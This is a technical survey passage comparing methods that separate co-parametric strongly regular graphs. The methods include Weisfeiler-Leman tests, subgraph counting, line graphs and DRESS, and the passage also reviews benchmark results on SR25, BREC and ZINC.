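Marking two non-adjacent points tells W(3) and Q(4, 3) apart. In both, the marked points have four common neighbours, and 18 other points are adjacent to neither marked point. In W(3), 16 of these 18 are adjacent to exactly one of the four common neighbours and two are adjacent to all four. In Q(4, 3), 12 are adjacent to exactly two and six to none. A network that makes its copies of the graph by deleting edges does not compute these counts.

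### Counting patterns and adding cells

Bouritsas and colleagues proposed counting in advance how many copies of each chosen small pattern contain a given vertex or edge, then using the counts as extra input to message passing. In the running example, counting four-vertex cliques separates the two graphs, because only the rook's graph contains them. Counting triangles or longer cycles on up to seven vertices doesn't help, because 2-FWL already determines how often they occur.

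Counting four-vertex cliques does not separate W(3) from Q(4, 3), because every point in both graphs lies in four of them. Counting copies of the complete bipartite graph K₃,₃, which has three vertices in each group and treewidth 3, does separate them. In W(3), each of the 360 triads with four centres forms a K₃,₃ with any three of those centres. This counts every K₃,₃ twice, once from each group, so there are 360 × 4 / 2 = 720 copies. Q(4, 3) has none, because no triad has more than two centres. Patterns chosen for one family of graphs may therefore fail to separate another.

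Bodnar and colleagues instead add a new object, called a cell, for every clique or ring and let it exchange messages with the vertices and edges it contains. Adding cells only for triangles does not separate co-parametric graphs. Every edge lies in λ triangles, and every triangle shares an edge with 3(λ − 1) others, so all cells of one kind receive the same messages. Adding cells for four-vertex cliques gives the rook's graph eight extra cells and the Shrikhande graph none.

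Cells on rings can also separate the pair if the rings must be chordless, meaning that no edge joins two non-consecutive vertices of the ring. The rook's graph has 36 chordless 4-cycles, which are its rectangles, while the Shrikhande graph has only 12. The other 4-cycles in the rook's graph each lie within one row or column and have chords. If we allow chords, both graphs have 60 cycles of length four.

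| Four-vertex subgraph | 4-cycles in each | Copies in the rook's graph | Copies in the Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| chordless 4-cycle | 1 | 36 | 12 |
| all edges but one | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| clique | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| total number of 4-cycles | | 60 | 60 |

Requiring rings to be chordless thus supplies the missing information. Checking four vertices for chords means checking all six pairs among them, as counting four-vertex cliques does.

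These networks fail to separate some graphs that 3-WL separates, although they can separate others that 3-WL cannot. Zhang, Luo and colleagues prove that for any finite set of connected patterns, the pattern-counting network cannot separate some graph with a cut vertex from some graph without one. The networks on cliques and rings also fail on some pairs of this kind. 2-FWL, and hence 3-WL, separates every graph with a cut vertex from every graph without one.

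### Turning edges into vertices

The line graph of G has one vertex for each edge of G, and two of its vertices are adjacent when the corresponding edges of G share an endpoint. The line graphs of the running pair each have 48 vertices. Every edge in the original graphs meets five others at each end, so both line graphs are regular of degree 10, and colour refinement cannot distinguish them.

2-FWL can distinguish some strongly regular graphs by their line graphs, partly because the line graphs are no longer strongly regular. Two edges uv and uw of a d-regular graph are adjacent vertices in its line graph. Their common neighbours there are the other d − 2 edges at u, plus the edge vw if v and w are adjacent. They therefore have d − 1 common neighbours if uv and uw lie in a triangle, and d − 2 otherwise. Both cases occur in any connected strongly regular graph that contains a triangle and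 is not complete, and Yang and Huang use such arguments to show that its line graph is not strongly regular. For connected graphs in general, taking the line graph at most twice gives a graph that is not strongly regular, unless the original is a cycle of three, four or five vertices.

Two graphs that are no longer strongly regular may still be indistinguishable to 2-FWL, since it also fails on many other graphs. In the running pair, both line graphs have 192 ordered pairs of adjacent vertices with five common neighbours and 288 with four. The line graphs differ in their non-adjacent pairs, which correspond to two edges ab and cd of the original graph that share no endpoint. The common neighbours of such a pair are whichever of ac, ad, bc and bd are also edges of the original graph.

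| Common neighbours in the line graph | Ordered pairs, rook's graph | Ordered pairs, Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 384 |
| 1 | 576 | 768 |
| 2 | 720 | 432 |
| 3 | 0 | 192 |
| 4 | 48 | 0 |

The last row counts cliques. Two disjoint edges have four common neighbours exactly when their endpoints form a four-vertex clique. Each clique contains three pairs of opposite edges, and each pair has two orders. Yang therefore obtains the number of four-vertex cliques in any graph as

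(1/6) × (number of ordered pairs of disjoint edges with four common neighbours in the line graph).

This gives 48 / 6 = 8 for the rook's graph and 0 for the Shrikhande graph after one round of 2-FWL.

Yang proves that if 3-WL separates two connected graphs, it also separates their line graphs, unless the two graphs are a triangle and a star with three leaves, which both have a triangle as their line graph. Whitney proved in 1932 that this is the only pair of non-isomorphic connected graphs with isomorphic line graphs, but his theorem does not guarantee that 3-WL can separate the line graphs of other pairs. Since 3-WL also separates the line graphs of the running pair, which it cannot separate directly, it is strictly stronger on line graphs than on the graphs themselves. The result extends to disconnected graphs if no component is a single vertex, a triangle or a three-leaf star.

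The proof uses the matrix B with a row for each vertex, a column for each edge, and a 1 where the vertex is an endpoint of the edge. The product BᵀB equals 2I plus the adjacency matrix of the line graph, while BBᵀ equals the adjacency matrix of the original graph plus the diagonal matrix of its degrees. 2-FWL on the line graph determines BᵀB and everything that matrix multiplication can derive from it. Yang shows how to recover the degrees of the original graph from this, then its adjacent pairs, then its pairs at each larger distance. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

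The relation reverses at the lowest levels, where 1-WL and 2-WL are strictly weaker on line graphs than on the original graphs. An edge between vertices of degrees a and b has degree a + b − 2 in the line graph, so an edge between two vertices of degree 3 and an edge between vertices of degrees 2 and 4 both have degree 4. Yang gives two eight-vertex graphs with different degrees whose line graphs 1-WL cannot tell apart.

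### Line graphs compared with 4-WL

Neither 3-WL on line graphs nor 4-WL on the original graphs separates everything that the other does. Yang gives an example in each direction.

4-WL is the weakest WL test that separates two graphs built from Steiner triple systems of order 13. Each system has 13 points and 26 blocks of three points, and any two points share exactly one block. The graph has a vertex for every point and every block, and an edge joins each block to its three points. One system has 13 sets of four blocks that cover just six points, and the other has eight, so counting these sets tells the graphs apart.

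The example in the other direction starts from the complete graph on five vertices. Each vertex becomes a group of eight vertices, one for each way to assign a bit to each of its four edges so that the sum is even. Two vertices in different groups are adjacent when their assignments give the same bit to the edge between their groups. A second graph follows the same rule, except that one group uses odd sums. The first graph has 64 five-vertex cliques, one for each consistent assignment of bits. The second has none, because a clique would count each edge's bit in two groups and make the total even, while one odd sum and four even sums make it odd. 4-WL cannot separate these two graphs, but 3-WL on their line graphs can.

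2-FWL on the line graph colours pairs of edges, and replacing one edge of a pair changes up to two vertices at once. It also separates the strongly regular graphs G and H on 256 vertices, which 4-WL cannot separate. If ab and cd are disjoint edges whose endpoints form a clique, the second round counts the edges that lie in a triangle with ab and in a four-vertex clique with cd. Each of these edges joins a or b to a common neighbour of all four vertices, so the count is twice the number of such neighbours.

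In G, four mutually adjacent vertices have either 0 or 16 common neighbours. H contains cliques with eight, such as

(0000, 0000), (1100, 1000), (0100, 0100), (1000, 1100).

The count for this clique is 16 in H, but every such count in G is either 0 or 32. Some pairs of edges in H therefore receive a colour that never occurs in G.

The line-graph test also separates the quadrangles W(3) and Q(4, 3). When the endpoints of two disjoint edges form a chordless 4-cycle, the number of other edges that form a chordless 4-cycle with each of the two is six in W(3) and two in Q(4, 3). In both quadrangles, two of these other edges come from the lines through the sides of the cycle. The remaining four in W(3) come from copies of K₃,₃.

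The memory and computation required depend on the number of edges m. On the running pair, 2-FWL on the line graph stores 48² = 2,304 colours, fewer than the 16³ = 4,096 that 3-FWL stores. But it makes 48³ = 110,592 substitutions per round, more than the 16⁴ = 65,536 that 3-FWL makes.

On a d-regular graph, the line-graph test stores fewer colours than 3-FWL when d is below 2√n, but makes fewer substitutions only when d is below 2n^{1/3}. The degree of a connected strongly regular graph is at least √(n − 1), so with more than 70 vertices the line-graph test makes more substitutions per round. In Yang's measurements on the 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6), the line-graph test took 230 seconds in total and 3-FWL took 48 seconds. Each of these graphs has 150 edges and 25 vertices, which gives 22,500 pairs of edges and 15,625 triples of vertices.

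### Deleting vertices and comparing edges

Castrillo Velilla's method, DRESS, keeps a number for each edge instead of a colour for each pair or triple. The number s(u, v) measures how similar the surroundings of u and v are. Every vertex also gets a loop, so that it counts as its own neighbour. The update is

s(u, v) ← Σₓ ( s(u, x) + s(x, v) ) / √( S(u) · S(v) ),

where x runs over all vertices that are neighbours of both u and v in this sense, and S(u) is the sum of s(u, x) over all neighbours x of u. From any positive starting values, the numbers converge to the same limit. The sorted list of limits then serves as the graph's fingerprint.

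This fingerprint cannot distinguish co-parametric graphs. Every loop has the value 2, and on a strongly regular graph all edges share one value t. The sum for an edge is 4 + 2(λ + 1)t, and S(u) is 2 + dt, so the limit satisfies

dt² − 2λt − 4 = 0.

For both graphs of the running pair, t is about 1.215.

DRESS therefore deletes each vertex in turn, computes the edge values of the remaining graph and combines the results into a fingerprint. Consider an edge between two neighbours of the deleted vertex v. Before the deletion, its ends had two common neighbours, v and one other vertex. That other vertex is adjacent to v in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. Since the update sums over common neighbours, this difference affects the values, and Castrillo Velilla found that the fingerprints differ. Colour refinement does not detect this difference because each vertex collects its neighbours'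 colours without checking which of them are adjacent.

For the running pair, DRESS computes 16 × 42 = 672 edge values. The time for one graph is proportional to n · m · d times the number of rounds the values take to converge. In Castrillo Velilla's tests, they typically converged within 30 rounds.

Single deletion fails on the quadrangles W(3) and Q(4, 3) because the vertex-deleted subgraphs of the two graphs give the update the same counts. After the deletion of v, each subgraph has three kinds of edges. Castrillo Velilla attributes the failure to symmetry, which makes all 40 vertex-deleted subgraphs of either graph isomorphic to one another. Symmetry cannot be the full explanation, since the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph have the same property and DRESS separates them.

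| Edge between | Number of edges | Common neighbours of its ends | Limit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| two neighbours of v | 12 | one neighbour of v | 0.619 |
| a neighbour and a non-neighbour of v | 108 | two non-neighbours of v | 0.803 |
| two non-neighbours of v | 108 | one neighbour and one non-neighbour of v | 0.765 |

The axioms of a quadrangle determine every count in this table. For example, if an edge joins two non-neighbours of v, the line through its ends has two other points, and exactly one of them is adjacent to v. The update therefore gives the same three equations for both graphs. The limit is unique, so the fingerprints must agree.

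Deleting one vertex at a time fails to separate the two quadrangles for the same reason that edge-deleted copies do. The deleted vertex and the two ends of an edge always form a triple with at least one edge, but the quadrangles differ only in triples without edges. Deleting two vertices at a time removes this restriction. Castrillo Velilla found that it separates the pair, though it requires 780 subgraphs per graph instead of 40.

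The following table lists the storage each method needs on a 16-vertex graph and its results on the three pairs. The results for marked copies assume that the network runs message passing on each copy separately.

| Method | Values stored | Running pair | W(3) and Q(4, 3) | G and H, 256 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distances or resistances | 256 | no | no | no |
| marking one vertex | 256 | no | no | no |
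| marking or deleting one edge | 768 | yes | no | no |
| marking two non-adjacent vertices | 1,152 | yes | yes | no |
| counting four-vertex cliques | 32 | yes | no | no |
| DRESS with one deletion | 672 | yes | no | no |
| 2-FWL on the line graph | 2,304 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3-FWL | 4,096 | yes | yes | no |

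## What the experiments measured

### Three test sets

Most experiments on strongly regular graphs use SR25, the Spence collection or BREC as their test set. SR25 consists of the 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6), which form 105 pairs.

The Spence collection has 43,703 graphs in 12 families. Only pairs within a family are hard, and there are 559,974,510 of them. About 95% of these pairs come from one family, the 32,548 graphs with parameters srg(36, 15, 6, 6), so a success rate over all pairs mostly describes that family. The srg(28, 12, 6, 4) family contributes four graphs and six pairs.

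Wang and Zhang introduced BREC in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (2024). It has 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, and 1-WL cannot separate any of the pairs. The next table gives its make-up and the number of pairs that each of three tests separates.

| Group | Pairs | 3-WL | 3-WL on line graphs | 4-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic (small graphs that are not regular) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
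| simple regular | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| strongly regular | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4-vertex condition | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| distance-regular | 20 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| extension (aimed at particular extensions of message passing) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cai-Fürer-Immerman | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| total | 400 | 270 | 359 | 380 |

The four regular groups together contain 140 pairs. Graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition are also strongly regular, so BREC has 70 strongly regular pairs in all. The 20 BREC pairs that 4-WL cannot distinguish are all of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman type.

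### How BREC tests a network

A network's outputs contain rounding errors, so two outputs that should be equal may differ slightly. BREC needs a rule for telling such noise from a real difference. Marey and Laclau (2026), in *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which handles one pair of graphs at a time:

1. Make 32 copies of each graph, with the vertices in a different order each time.
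2. Train a fresh network on these copies for up to 20 passes, with a loss that penalises similar outputs for the two graphs.
3. Match each copy of one graph with a copy of the other and subtract their outputs. Each output has 16 numbers, so this gives 32 difference vectors with 16 entries.
4. Compute T² = 32 · d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄, where d̄ is the average difference and S the covariance matrix of the differences.
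5. Repeat the comparison with copies of the same graph on both sides. The pair counts as separated only if T² exceeds 72.34 for the two different graphs and stays below it in this control.

The threshold comes from a standard statistical test. If the differences were normally distributed around zero, T² would exceed 72.34 about 5% of the time. The control detects networks whose output depends on the order of the vertices, because such a network would also "separate" a graph from itself.

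BREC trains and tests a network on the same pair of graphs, so its score counts how often training finds weights that separate them. The score does not measure whether the network could separate graphs it was not trained on.

### Line graphs

In 2024, Yang and Huang ran 3-WL, 4-WL and a trained PPGN on 120 of BREC's regular pairs. They describe 70 of these as strongly regular, presumably the 50 labeled that way in BREC plus the 20 that satisfy the 4-vertex condition. On the original graphs, 3-WL and PPGN separated none of the 70, and 4-WL separated them all. When they replaced each graph with its line graph, 3-WL and PPGN separated all 70.

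The PPGN result is more informative because only the input changed, not the architecture. Training also found suitable weights every time. It did not do so for the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs. 3-WL separates 60 of those pairs with or without line graphs, but PPGN separated 22 using the original graphs and 15 using the line graphs. Yang and Huang attribute this to the size of the graphs, which taking the line graph increases further.

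Yang extended the comparison in September 2026 to all of SR25 and BREC. On SR25, 3-WL separated all 105 pairs when applied to line graphs, while plain 3-WL separated none. On BREC, 3-WL on line graphs separated 359 of the 400 pairs, and plain 3-WL separated 270. The whole gain on BREC comes from its 140 regular pairs, of which 3-WL on line graphs separated 139 and plain 3-WL separated 50.

The remaining 41 pairs are one distance-regular pair and 40 Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs, of which 4-WL can separate only 20. Replacing the graphs with their line graphs did not change the 3-WL result for any of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs.

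Yang also built a network that applies joint replacement to pairs of edges, and tested it with random, untrained weights on four vertex orders of each graph. A pair of graphs counted as separated only if the closest outputs of the two graphs were farther apart than any two outputs of the same graph, by a margin of about 0.0027. The network's results matched those of the deterministic test on every pair in both sets.

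So these separations do not depend on training to find the right weights. Random weights worked less well in the PPGNs of Raj and colleagues. Yang used sine functions between the layers and combined information from several layers in the final output. Both choices may have helped, but Yang did not test how much each one mattered. The experiment also does not show that the network can learn a prediction task.

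### Networks on triples and other results from 2026

Yu and colleagues trained three versions of FloydNet under BREC's protocol. Of BREC's 400 graph pairs, the version that works on pairs of vertices separated 270, the version on triples 380 and the version on quadruples 399. Each version separated exactly the same graph pairs as the folklore test on tuples of the same length. Their theory gives only an upper bound on FloydNet's power, so this agreement is the best evidence so far that attention loses little in practice, though it may not hold for other graphs.

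The version on triples separated all 140 regular pairs, including the distance-regular pair that 3-WL on line graphs does not separate. The version on quadruples failed on one Cai-Fürer-Immerman pair.

Marey and Laclau tested a method that needs less computation. Their message-passing network receives two extra numbers for each edge: the length of the shortest cycle through it, and how many cycles of that length contain it. In a strongly regular graph with λ > 0, every edge lies on exactly λ triangles, so every edge gets the same two numbers and the network is no more powerful than 1-WL. They proved that it must fail on all the strongly regular, 4-vertex-condition and distance-regular pairs in BREC, 90 in total. It failed on all 90 and separated 194 of the other 310.

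The table compares the methods. A dash means that the studies do not report a score.

| Method | Theoretical bound | Weights | SR25 (105) | BREC, strongly regular (70) | BREC, all regular (140) | BREC, total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest cycles as edge features | 1-WL on strongly regular graphs with λ > 0 | trained | – | 0 | 49 | 194 |
| 3-GNN, all replacements | set-based 3-WL | trained | 0 | 0 | 50 | 207 |
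| PPGN | 3-WL | trained | 0 | 0 | 50 | 233 |
| FloydNet on pairs | 3-WL | trained | – | 0 | 50 | 270 |
| PPGN on line graphs | 3-WL on line graphs | trained | – | 70 | – | – |
| Yang's network on pairs of edges | 3-WL on line graphs | random | 105 | 70 | 139 | 359 |
| FloydNet on triples | 4-WL | trained | – | 70 | 140 | 380 |
| FloydNet on quadruples | 5-WL | trained | – | 70 | 140 | 399 |
| DRESS, one deletion | none proved | no weights | 105 | – | – | – |

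PPGN's total of 233 comes from Wang and Zhang's original study. Other networks from before 2025 did better on the regular pairs. Yu and colleagues list 100 out of 140 for I²-GNN and 106 for KP-GNN, both of which use subgraphs around each vertex. Those were once the leading scores, but several methods now separate all or nearly all of the regular pairs. Yu and colleagues also fed KP-GNN's precomputed features into FloydNet on pairs. This raised FloydNet's score on the regular pairs from 50 to 106, the same as KP-GNN's, and its total from 270 to 326.

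Networks with the same theoretical bound can score differently. PPGN and FloydNet on node pairs are both bounded by 3-WL, which separates 60 of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs. FloydNet, with 32 layers, separated all 60. PPGN separated 23 in Wang and Zhang's study, 22 in Yang and Huang's and none in Marey and Laclau's, who used only two layers to save memory. On the strongly regular pairs, where training cannot help, all three scores are 0.

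### Half a billion pairs

Castrillo Velilla tested far more pairs than anyone else above, using DRESS with one deleted vertex. His 51,718 strongly regular graphs include the whole Spence collection and 8,015 graphs from other sources. They fall into 16 families, which give 576,107,171 pairs of graphs from the same family. DRESS gave the two graphs in every such pair different fingerprints, except for the point graphs of W(3) and Q(4, 3), which need two deletions to tell apart.

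The method computes its fingerprints to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a tiny difference between two fingerprints could be a rounding error. Castrillo Velilla therefore measured the gap between fingerprints, meaning the largest difference between matching entries of the sorted lists. For the 11 families with at most 200 graphs, he checked every pair. Apart from the known collision, the smallest gap was 137 times the tolerance, so these separations are clearly not rounding errors.

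But those 11 families contain only 34,992 pairs. The five large families contain the other 576 million, and he measured the gap for 2,000 random pairs in each. The smallest gap in these samples was about 1,950 times the tolerance. The samples suggest that typical pairs are well separated, but the closest pair among 530 million is probably much closer than the closest among 2,000. For most pairs, the only evidence is that the computed fingerprints were not identical.

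According to Castrillo Velilla, Duda had already separated the Spence collection in 2024 with quantities designed for strongly regular graphs. These quantities come from powers of the adjacency matrix restricted to the surroundings of a vertex or an edge. The vertex quantities alone left four pairs unseparated, and the edge quantities separated those. DRESS adds a method that was not designed for this one class of graphs.

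### Whether real data needs this power

A 2022 study by Zopf, cited in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, 2026), found that 1-WL distinguishes most graphs in many real-world benchmarks. A similar count for 3-WL does not seem to exist, but since 3-WL is stronger, it would fail on no more graphs than 1-WL.

For molecules we can say more. No two molecules form a co-parametric pair of strongly regular graphs if every atom has bonds to at most four others. In a connected strongly regular graph of degree d, every vertex is within two steps of every other, so there are at most d² + 1 vertices. For d = 4 that is 17, and for smaller d it is at most 10. The smallest co-parametric pair has 16 vertices, so only two cases remain:

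- With 16 vertices, the identity from the start becomes 4(3 − λ) = 11μ, which has no solution with μ > 0.
- With 17 vertices, it becomes 4(3 − λ) = 12μ, which forces λ = 0 and μ = 1. The eigenvalues other than 4 would then be the two irrational solutions of x² = −x + 3, each occurring eight times. All the eigenvalues would add up to 4 − 8 = −4, but they must add up to 0.

3-WL could still confuse molecules whose graphs are not strongly regular, but it identifies every graph of treewidth at most 2, including simple chains of fused rings such as naphthalene. Any two molecules it confuses must therefore both have treewidth at least 3, which requires more interconnected rings than these chains have.

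Flora and colleagues stress that being able to separate the graphs in a dataset is not enough to predict their properties. The question is then whether 3-WL can determine the useful quantities, such as the number of rings of a certain size.

Marey and Laclau's experiment on ZINC comes closest to testing this. ZINC is a set of 12,000 molecules, each with a chemical score to predict. They used the same chemical inputs and the same network of about 100,000 weights throughout, and changed only the structural information attached to each edge. The errors are averages over four runs.

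| Information on each edge | Average test error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.204 |
| number of triangles | 0.215 |
| number of cycles of lengths 3 and 4 | 0.202 |
| number of cycles of lengths 3 to 6 | 0.115 |
| number of cycles of lengths 3 to 8 | 0.101 |
| length and number of the shortest cycles | 0.093 |

The feature in the last row separated no strongly regular pair in BREC, but it more than halved the error. Most of the improvement appears with cycles of up to six atoms, whose number 3-WL determines on every graph. Of the lengths used, only length 8 has counts that 3-WL does not determine in general. Adding lengths 7 and 8 lowered the error by 0.0145, barely more than the standard deviation between runs (0.012 without them and 0.009 with them). The network with the longer cycles also had about 13% fewer weights, which may have slightly reduced its accuracy. These results cover only one dataset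 and one target, but they give no clear sign that information beyond 3-WL helps.

Flora and colleagues (2026) study features derived from Laplacian eigenvectors and from counts of walks. Practitioners usually truncate both kinds to save time. On real datasets, combining the two worked better than using either alone. Even without truncation, neither kind distinguishes strongly regular graphs that have the same parameters.

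In *Message-passing graph persistence*, Franco, Moura and colleagues (2026) add the edges of a graph in an order that depends on vertex features, run a round of message passing after each step, and record when components merge and cycles appear. Their method beat related ones on most of the datasets they tried. But if all vertices start with the same features, the method adds all edges in a single step. It then records only the number of components and independent cycles and the result of one round of colour refinement, which are the same for any two connected strongly regular graphs with equal parameters.

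Yu and colleagues offer a more direct test of the step from 1-WL to 3-WL, with mixed results. They ran the version of FloydNet that works on pairs on five datasets that require information from distant parts of a graph. It was clearly the best of the listed methods on two. On one of these, where the task is to predict contacts between atoms, it scored 0.614 against 0.359 for the runner-up. It came second on another dataset and trailed several networks that need less computation on the two peptide datasets. The networks differ in much besides their separating power, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of that power alone. Yu and colleagues built the versions that work on triples and quadruples only for BREC, so there is no matching result for 4-WL.

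A cleaner experiment would change only the separating power. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (Talhi, Wolf and Monod, 2026) comes close by keeping the message-passing layers and replacing the final pooling step. The new step groups pairs of vertices that a symmetry of the graph can exchange. It let networks separate pairs of graphs that ordinary pooling cannot, and it improved or matched their accuracy on real data. However, the comparison used graphs that are hard for plain message passing and did not test power beyond 3-WL. Symmetry would also not be enough to separate all of SR25, because two of its 15 graphs have no symmetries except the identity, so the new step would form the same trivial groups in both.

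### Strongly regular graphs as a benchmark

These graphs allow a cleaner check than most real datasets, mainly because theory predicts the result exactly. A network bounded by 3-WL must score 0 on SR25, so any other score means there is a mistake, such as an output that depends on the order of the vertices. Separating even one pair refutes the claim that a new architecture is no stronger than 3-WL. The graphs also have no labels, so a network cannot use chemistry or other hints to tell them apart.

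SR25 no longer helps rank strong methods, because 4-WL, 3-WL on line graphs and DRESS all separate every pair in it, although they differ in power and none of them is complete. Every SR25 score in the table is either 0 or 105, so the 105 pairs give little more information than one pair would. BREC's total score shows finer differences between methods, but it depends on how many pairs of each kind Wang and Zhang chose to include. Marey and Laclau's network separates almost half of BREC's pairs without separating any strongly regular pair.

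These graphs also differ from the ones people want to make predictions about. A perfect score shows that a network can detect a certain kind of structure, but on the evidence above, it does not reliably predict the network's error on molecules. Nor is a score of 0 a reason to reject a network for use on molecules.

Harder strongly regular pairs could restore some of the benchmark's value for comparing strong methods. The point graphs of W(3) and Q(4, 3) would test methods that delete a single vertex or edge, and the 256-vertex graphs G and H would test 4-WL. However, G and H require a lot of computation. For each graph, 3-FWL would have to colour about 17 million triples, and 3-WL on the line graph would have to colour about 236 million pairs of edges, even in its less demanding folklore form.
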